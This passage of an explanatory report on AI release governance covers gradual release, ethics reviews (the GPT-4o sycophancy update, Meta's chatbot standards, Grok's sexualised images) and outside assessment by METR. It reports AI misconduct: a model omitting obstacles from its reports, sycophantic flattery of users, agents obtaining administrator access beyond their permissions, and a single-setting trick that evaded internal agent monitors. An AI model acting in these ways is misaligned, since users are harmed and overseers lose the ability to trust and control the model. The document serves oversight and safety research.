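Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws first. Members included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not putting on general sale. Outsiders could therefore examine the evidence for withholding the model, which they could not do with GPT-6.1 Astra.

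Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted users eventually to be able to deploy models of the same class safely, according to a statement quoted in WaveSpeed's *What is Claude Mythos Preview*. On June 9, fifteen weeks after its staff began using Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5, its first model of that class for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

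Fable 5 was more capable than any model Anthropic had released, so the danger remained. The difference was the safeguards, which were meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards in a separate model, Claude Mythos 5, for the organisations that already had access to Mythos Preview.

This is a reasonable way to use a delay, provided the new safeguards work. The delay also gave defenders a few months' head start, though many organisations need longer to update old equipment. Delaying cost Anthropic less than abandoning the model would have, because it charged Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

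### Learning from gradual release

A gradual release starts with a small group of users and adds more as the developer learns how the model behaves. Supporters argue that developers learn things this way that no test can reveal. Customers bring tasks that testers would never think of, in such enormous numbers that rare failures show up. They also notice unwelcome changes that nobody measured, such as the flattery that followed an update to GPT-4o in 2025. The developer can correct or withdraw the model as long as it runs on the developer's own computers.

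The developer has to collect the evidence. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use it with tools, partly to find out what to improve.

Developers can also use the 3/n calculation to estimate roughly how long each stage should last. If the first users account for 1% of an expected million tasks a day, the model does 10,000 tasks a day. After five days with no failures, the developer can be 95% confident of fewer than 60 failures a day at full scale. After thirty days with no failures, that limit falls to 10. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A stage that short can reveal common faults but provides little evidence about rare ones.

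The first users may also differ from later ones. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reports that in June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. Such screening keeps dangerous people out, so a first month with few problems reveals little about what they will do once they get access. It also reveals little about how children and people in distress will use the model, since they are unlikely to be among the vetted users.

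Some failures also stay hidden from users. If a model leaves an obstacle out of its report, as GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes does, the user may believe the work went well and never complain. The developer then needs its own record of what the model did, and someone to compare that record with the model's report.

Competition can make the stages too short to be useful. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had begun selling models with strong hacking abilities to the public two weeks after limiting comparable abilities to vetted security teams. This slightly overstates the change, because the public version refuses more requests and OpenAI reserved the less restricted one for a smaller approved group. But the underlying ability is substantial. In a test based on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and the engine that runs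 its code, GPT-6.2 Astra ran an attacker's instructions in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The public's protection therefore depends on refusals that OpenAI had to strengthen shortly before the launch.

Gradual release also raises an ethical objection, because it is an experiment on the first users and on anyone their use affects. The Bing users in India did not know they were taking part. Developers can tell early users what is still uncertain and give them an easy way to report problems, but they cannot get consent from everyone else affected. The method is therefore reasonable for faults that are small, visible and reversible, but hard to defend where a single failure could kill many people.

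Publishing a model's weights rules out a gradual release, because anyone can copy them and the developer cannot get them back. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed, for the second time, the release of its first open-weight model in years so that it could run more safety tests. Somatirtha's *OpenAI Pulls Brakes on Open-Weight AI Model* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, did not know how long the tests would take. OpenAI released the weights that August.

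## Reviewing how models treat the people who use them

An ethics review is meant to catch harms that fall far below the thresholds for catastrophic harm. For example, a model might flatter someone into not taking medicine they need, or help a teenager make a degrading picture of a classmate.

### What the review has to cover

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear, from empty praise to agreement with a delusion. Emotional dependence develops when someone relies on a chatbot for comfort at the expense of relationships with other people. Sexual content is risky partly because the model cannot verify that the user is an adult. Children may also take a chatbot's affection or advice more seriously than adults do. Images of real people affect those shown in them, who may never have used the product and cannot object before the images spread.

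Many of these harms are small in any one conversation, but the models have many users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at 500 million in spring 2025. If the model dangerously encouraged one in 10,000 of them, that would be 50,000 people a week.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* reports that the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that this design reinforces delusions and encourages dangerous behaviour. No court has yet tested these claims.

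### Why one pass mark is not enough

Warmth is harder to score than hacking ability. A higher score on a hacking test means a more dangerous model, so reviewers can choose a score at which to act, but the same reassurance can help a nervous student and harm someone in a manic episode. Users' dependence on a model builds up over weeks, so reviewers will miss it if they grade one reply at a time. Users' ratings are a poor guide too, because people often enjoy flattery.

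Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures and did worse on health questions.

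| Measure | October 7 version | October 29 version |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in the health test, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench (health questions, adjusted for length) | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The 3.05-point fall on MentalHealthBench is probably real. OpenAI reported a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new version. If the old version's was similar, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, less than half the fall.

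Whether the update was an improvement depends on how a reviewer weighs flattery against accuracy. The new version still made fewer factual errors than the model OpenAI had offered in August. But OpenAI's release note gave no comparative results on flattery, so outsiders could see the loss in accuracy but not any reduction in flattery. The catastrophic risk review didn't help settle the question, since OpenAI kept the same safeguards for both versions.

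An average score can hide a decline on one measure behind a gain on another. Suppose a model's score for avoiding flattery rises from 60 to 80 while its accuracy score falls from 90 to 80. Its average rises from 75 to 80, so it now clears a pass mark of 78, even though people who ask it about drug doses are worse off. Reviewers can avoid this by setting a minimum score for each harm and limiting how far any score may fall between versions. They still need people to read long conversations and judge what the scores don't measure.

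For a few harms, good results elsewhere cannot make up for any failures. A company should not release a model that sexualises children in 0.1% of attempts, even if it did well on everything else.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. One of them, which it finished rolling out on April 25, 2025, made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. One user wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine.

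OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how the company reviewed a model update. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

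One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. An example with invented numbers shows how such a reward can change which answer training favours. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, so training favours the honest answer. Users give the honest answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.8. If the two signals count equally, the honest answer averages 0.70 and the flattering one 0.75, so training favours the flattering answer.

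Most of the test results looked good. OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions, including some about its behaviour, and found little wrong. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it.

OpenAI's expert testers spend long periods talking to each new model before launch, and a few reported that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec explicitly discouraged such behaviour and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance.

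OpenAI had to weigh good A/B test results against testers' vague unease. It launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test was misleading because flattery raises approval, so the harmful behavior improved the results. A company that abandoned every launch that made a tester uneasy would release very little, but a short delay would have been better. Testers could have sent both versions a few hundred messages in which someone proposes something unwise, and counted how often each version agreed.

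OpenAI withdrew the update quickly, and the whole episode lasted roughly five days. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring it could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

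OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Previously, the tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers to high-stakes questions such as those about suicide. It had used its tests for deception and false statements mainly to track progress. OpenAI now promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned an early trial for users who volunteered to give direct feedback, and promised to publish the known limitations of each update.

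### Why every update needs a review

OpenAI had expected the April update to be subtle and did not announce it. Afterwards it concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". In one respect an update can need more care than a new product, because it replaces something people already depend on, and they don't choose the change. Edits to the system prompt need the same scrutiny. If OpenAI could remove much of the sycophancy overnight by editing the prompt, a careless edit could presumably add as much.

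OpenAI now publishes safety tests for at least some updates. When it changed GPT-5 in October 2025, it compared the new version with the August version and introduced test sets for emotional reliance and mental health. AI graders checked whether each answer broke the company's policies. This is a minimum standard, since an answer can comply with every policy and still be bad for the person reading it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, a system card from 2026, reports safety results for the models at their lowest reasoning settings, because most people use them that way. This is sensible, since a model given more time to think may behave better than it does for most users.

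Under its new rules, OpenAI tested the Luna update, found that it did worse on mental health, and disclosed the result. It had done none of this for sycophancy in April 2025. OpenAI still released the update, which may have been a reasonable trade-off. But it did not publish how large a decline in performance would have blocked the release, so its promise to block updates for bad behaviour is still hard to check.

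### Meta's chatbot standards

An ethics review can also approve rules it should reject. In August 2025 Reuters disclosed an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out in more than 200 pages what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta AI and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards (Taipei Times, 2025, from Reuters).

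The standards let chatbots have romantic or sensual conversations with children. They also let chatbots generate false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, according to the report as carried by Global News. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. PC Gamer quotes Meta as saying the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which it said prohibit content that sexualises children. The company did not comment on the rule about demeaning people for characteristics such as race. The Decoder reported that Meta later blocked its chatbots from having romantic conversations with teenagers or discussing self-harm with them.

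If Meta's explanation is right, its general policy prohibited what its working instructions allowed, and the people who signed the instructions either missed the conflict or did not object to it. Reuters' report does not establish which. A signature on a document this long shows that someone approved it, but is weak evidence that they read the page on children. A company could require separate approval for the few most important rules, and record who approved each one and why.

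More thorough testing of the model would not have solved this problem, because a grader who follows bad rules will pass a model that obeys them. The rules therefore need their own review, preferably by a group that includes people who had no part in writing them.

Good rules are not enough to protect users. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17, with stronger protections. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media for families, tested this version extensively and found that it failed in five key areas.

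### Grok's images of real people

Around the turn of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real people in photographs. In December, xAI had built Grok's image-editing tools into the social network X, so any user could alter someone's picture with a short request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from December 29, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok".

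Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in their Washington Post investigation, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The teams also struggled to find out whom to contact at xAI. For most of 2025, xAI's own safety team had two or three people, who worked to prevent major harms such as users building cyberweapons. A small group of senior leaders handled other responsibilities, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving.

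Users had complained too. In June 2025, a post objecting to Grok undressing women in images drew more than 27 million views. One person who worked on the image generator estimated that it complied with about 90% of requests to undress women.

X's existing filters were poorly suited to the new tool because they mainly caught child abuse images by matching them against a database of known ones, which would not include a newly edited photograph. Developers can instead use a classifier that looks for visual signs of abuse. In November 2026, OpenAI announced one that flagged 48% fewer images than before in early tests by its partners, while finding the same number of abusive ones.

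X had also written formal risk assessments, which EU law requires of very large platforms. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X or closely related to it. X's reporting has since improved only slightly. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, write that X now acknowledges that AI makes such images cheaper to produce but treats them mostly as made elsewhere. An assessor should therefore check what a report leaves out before reading its ratings.

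Outside pressure forced the change after months of internal warnings had failed to do so. Grok first limited image generation to paying users, which critics said was a way of making money from the abuse. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation on January 12 (Ofcom, 2026). Late on January 14, xAI said it had restricted image editing for all Grok users, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026).

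*Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* describes how nine Reuters reporters tested Grok after X announced restrictions on such images. Grok's public account had largely stopped producing them, but the separate chatbot still did, even after the reporters warned that the subject did not consent. Before a company announces a fix, it should test every version of its product with the kinds of requests that produced the original abuse.

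xAI also had a commercial reason to hesitate. Musk had championed a measure called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people talk to the chatbot, and Grok's average daily downloads rose 72% in the first 19 days of January compared with the same days in December. As with GPT-4o, the figures that managers watched were improving while the product did harm.

Regulators are still working out whether X broke the law. The European Commission is investigating, among other things, whether X assessed Grok's features before adding them to the site (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In October, Ofcom said it had gathered extensive evidence but had not reached a decision (*Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*). Ofcom could not investigate images made in the standalone Grok service because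 the law did not fully cover chatbots, but it persuaded the company, now called SpaceXAI, to add restrictions there.

### OpenAI's well-being council and adult mode

OpenAI has tried to bring outside expertise into decisions like these. In October 2025 it announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, whose members study subjects such as child development, mental health and how people relate to technology. *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (OpenAI, 2025) defines the council's role as advising and asking questions, and states, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

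Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults, which surprised his own staff. "We are not the elected moral police of the world," he wrote. OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026. The members unanimously opposed it, although OpenAI had already told them it would go ahead, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that AI erotica could foster unhealthy dependence and that minors would find a way to access it. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach".

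OpenAI's system for estimating age had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. With about 100 million underage users a week, that error rate could have let as many as 12 million minors into ChatGPT's Adult Mode. Even a 1% error rate would have let in a million. A stricter system would shut out more adults by mistake, and some adults were already complaining that they had been misclassified as teenagers, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*.

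OpenAI postponed ChatGPT's adult mode in early March, saying that other work was a higher priority for more users and that "getting the experience right will take more time". Later that month it put the plan on hold indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial Times, attributed the hold to pressure from staff, investors and advisors. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reported that OpenAI wanted to wait for long-term research. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date in September.

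OpenAI dropped adult mode, as its council wanted, but the council's advice was probably not decisive. The advisers, whom OpenAI had chosen, objected unanimously, yet the company kept the plan for about two months and dropped it once investors were worried too. OpenAI was also cutting side projects to concentrate on business customers, and the Grok scandal had just shown how badly sexual AI content could go wrong. Without those pressures, OpenAI could have launched adult mode despite the council's objection.

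The council has had more influence on features OpenAI already wanted. Its members helped decide which parental controls to build first and how to word the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI also worked with them on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Advisers without a veto can improve a product this way, but they have much less influence when they advise against building it.

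Giving such a council the power to delay a launch is easier to defend than giving it a veto. Erotica for adults is legal in many places, and a small panel picked by the company has no obvious right to forbid it for hundreds of millions of people. With a power to delay, the council could, for example, have held the launch until the age check met an agreed error rate, and the board could have overruled it in writing. Adults would have got the feature eventually, but OpenAI would first have had to deal with the most measurable of the council's objections.

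### Signs that an ethics review works

An assessor can start by asking for the objections reviewers wrote down before a decision, along with the replies. How models should treat users is contentious, so a year of approvals with no recorded dissent suggests that reviewers are not reading closely or do not feel free to object. Vague objections belong in the record too. If a tester writes that a model feels off, someone should have to find out why before launch.

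The assessor should then look for a launch that the reviewers delayed, and check whether the delay changed the product. Reviewers who have never delayed a launch may not have the power to. What happens to people who object also matters. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed adult mode and later lost the job. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* reports that OpenAI attributes the dismissal to an allegation of sex discrimination, which Beiermeister denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but either way other employees may become more cautious about objecting. A company can reduce that fear by requiring someone outside the product's chain of command to approve any dismissal of a reviewer who has recently objected to a launch.

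Complaints also have to reach someone who can act on them. X's safety staff did not know whom to call at xAI. An assessor can test this by submitting a realistic complaint and timing how long it takes to reach a reviewer who can pause the feature. The assessor should repeat the test as someone without an account, because the people in Grok's pictures were often not its users.

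## Letting outside reviewers in

Outsiders need a company's permission to see its monitoring logs, its unreleased models or its reviewers' objections, though anyone can send it a test complaint. Developers mostly let outsiders in by having them test a finished model, review a risk report (a periodic document on the models' dangers, the safeguards and the remaining risk), or work as embedded assessors, independent reviewers with access much like an employee's. A company can also set up an internal audit team, which reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it checks.

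| Arrangement | Access | Independence | Timing | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a finished model | The model, usually over the internet | Separate organisation; the company chooses what to provide | Shortly before release | Varies; some testers need the company's permission |
| Reviewing a risk report | The company's argument, sometimes with private data | Separate organisation; the company writes the case under review | Often two or three months after the report | The reviewer publishes; the company may redact |
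| Embedded assessment | Internal systems, staff and documents | Separate organisation, working inside the company | From a few days to continuous | At Anthropic, no approval needed, but limited redactions |
| Internal audit | Potentially everything | Employees or contractors who answer to the board | All year, under a plan the board approves | Normally none |

### Testing a finished model

Testing from outside takes fairly few resources, and several groups can run similar tests and compare results. But it reveals little about how the company itself uses the model. Around the time METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026, agents inside OpenAI were gaining administrator access to a shared service. No outside test could have revealed this, because the access depended on OpenAI's own network and monitoring.

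Government bodies also test models. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation began doing so by agreement with developers, without a legal power to inspect. In late 2024, under earlier names, they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, covering biology, hacking and software development. Both can draw on government expertise in weapons and cyberattacks that a nonprofit may lack.

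The institutes also try to break safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. Testing that continues after release can catch flaws that the first round missed. The American centre had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. After release, the centre found two security flaws in it, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

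According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations. When a company announces that a government institute has tested its model, it helps to know which version the institute tested, for how long, and whether the company fixed any problems the institute found.

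### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which is reached when the company makes two years of progress in one. Before reaching it, Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development more closely. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its models had not reached the threshold, and it invited METR to check.

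METR worked with Anthropic's data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its description of the evidence, which included:

- test scores for unreleased models;
- records of computing power and of how efficiently Anthropic used it in training;
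- staff numbers, and which staff contributed to which advances;
- internal surveys, and documents on research that AI had done by itself;
- about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics.

In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information because it considered it too sensitive.

#### The estimate

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

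Much of the evidence METR could publish came from test scores. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into a single index, and METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If it had been gaining 10 points a year, it would now be gaining about 19.

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* relays the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that Anthropic trained its Mythos model in a much larger run than earlier ones, and that larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If that jump accounted for 5 of the 19 points in the example, the underlying pace would be 14 points a year, which matches Ord's estimate of 1.4 times the old pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and almost every variation of its analysis put the new pace at about twice the old one.

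The difference matters because a speedup of 1.4 would be well below Anthropic's threshold, while 1.9 is so close that the true speedup could be above or below it.

METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speedup came from AI. On a simple reading, without AI, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. The timing supports METR's estimate, because the speedup began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have contributed at first, but METR doubted that they could explain why the speedup had lasted.

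The staff's self-reports are weaker evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI. People are poor judges of their own productivity. In METR's own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved a lot since, but that does not make people better at estimating their own speed.

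METR acknowledged that it might be overstating the acceleration. Progress may have sped up less on "messy" work, which is hard to define and grade, than on tasks that software can grade. Anthropic may also have underestimated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR's team disagreed on some points.

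The evidence for a substantial acceleration is good, but the case for a full doubling is less certain. What Anthropic removed makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether AI caused most of the acceleration.

#### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

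Outsiders can therefore argue about the index, as Ord did. But they largely have to trust METR's judgement that AI caused most of the acceleration, and that no shortage of computing power, data or ideas was likely to stop it within a year. METR had changed its view of these possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detail, so a second opinion would be valuable.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

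That is a good reason not to publish the details, but Anthropic could still show them to more people in private. A second evaluator or a government institute could read the full report and say publicly whether it agreed. thezvi wants Congress to see the report.

#### What METR found about the August risk report

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before. For a pilot report in 2025, Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (May 2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed to reveal much about overall risk.

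In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic wrote in the public version of the August report that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Anthropic's wording was true, but a reader could easily have imagined a factor of 1.3, and nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Only a reviewer with the private figures could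 have established this.

The review was also slow compared with the pace of model development. METR published it almost four months after the July 15 cut-off date, and by then Anthropic had finished training two more unreleased models. A review of a risk report can show whether a company reasons carefully and reports honestly, but it may come too late to affect how the company uses the models it covers.

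On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress. Its policy counts expected speedups as well as observed ones, so Anthropic could reach this conclusion without accepting METR's estimate for its existing models.

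### Embedded assessment

A reviewer who works inside the company can investigate a surprise as soon as it comes up. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) gives an example from March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Changing a single setting could mislabel an agent's activity and make the monitors much less likely to check it. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

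The paper, published in September, sets out seven questions that a company and its assessors should settle before they start.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can assessors examine? | Agent monitoring; agents' security controls and permissions; alignment; other areas | At least the three named areas |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | The same access as employees doing similar work, with reasons for any refusal |
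| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | When the company chooses, at intervals, after events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| On what terms? | Access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree all four in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
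| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

Charnock and colleagues chose the first three areas because they are central to the risks of internal use, assessors can already examine them, and outsiders can learn little about them without inside access. On monitoring, assessors would check that the monitors cover the agents' important activity, that they recognise harmful behaviour, and that someone competent deals with the alerts. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI fell short on coverage and on dealing with alerts. On security, assessors would examine the limits on each agent and try to get an agent past them. On alignment, they would test for behaviour such as deception and cheating throughout a model's life, and judge whether the company's methods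 are likely to work on more capable models.

Charnock and colleagues would let the company check the assessors' report before publication and redact sensitive details, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. The assessors would keep editorial control and say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The company would then publish which recommendations it accepts and report on its progress.

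#### Companies that have begun

Anthropic has gone furthest. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators continuously and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. The evaluators are to verify that Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models.

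On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish without prior approval. Anthropic can request redactions only in limited areas, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR may describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

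These terms are much stronger than those for the November assessment, which began earlier and was separate from the embedded programme. It is unclear whether more of the evidence would have stayed in that report under the new terms, since some of what Anthropic removed may fall within the areas where they allow removal. METR's first reports from inside the company should show how much the new terms change.

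Anthropic has three tiers of outside reviewer. METR, so far the only group in the highest tier, can publish without approval. Groups in the middle tier can too, but they get less access. Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish.

OpenAI has hosted two short assessments. In the first, METR and Redwood Research spent six days investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In the second, published on October 22, one employee from each organisation spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system. METR reported several new vulnerabilities. Sam Altman has also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and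 Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support, a much weaker commitment.

### Internal audit

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit, which most large listed companies already have. Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work, and they report directly to the board. A chief audit executive proposes an audit plan based on the company's largest risks, and the board approves it.

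Auditors at an AI company could check its models, the systems around them and how people make decisions. Outside testers already do part of the work on models, so auditors would add most by checking systems and decisions. Their review of systems would cover who can access an unreleased model, what the logs record, how well the company protects its weights, and whether staff can respond to an incident. They would also check whether safety committees see the evidence they need to make decisions, whether warnings reach the board, and who can override a launch rule.

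A model could pass every test even if all of these controls failed. For instance, an auditor could have found Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India by comparing the approval date with the date the model first answered a member of the public.

Auditors can sample release decisions to check whether the company recorded them. If a company failed to record 10% of a large number of decisions, an auditor who examined 30 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one unrecorded decision (1 − 0.9³⁰). The auditor must choose the sample, because managers would naturally offer their best-documented launches.

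These findings also last longer than test results. Gomez and colleagues argue that conclusions about a model go out of date quickly as its design and the methods of attacking it change, while launch approval rules change less often. An annual audit might be enough for the rules, but auditors would have to check monitoring and access controls more often.

Members of an internal audit team may lack the expertise to question AI researchers, and may find it hard to stay independent in a fast-moving company led by its founder. Gomez and colleagues favour combining an internal chief auditor with outside specialists, which lets the company give people different levels of access. But the public normally does not see the results, so internal audit cannot replace outside assessment. Its main value is that directors learn of problems from someone other than the executives responsible for them.

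### Objections to outside review

#### Leaks

An assessor who learns how a company trains its models could take that knowledge to a competitor, and attackers might find an evaluator easier to break into than a large AI company. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

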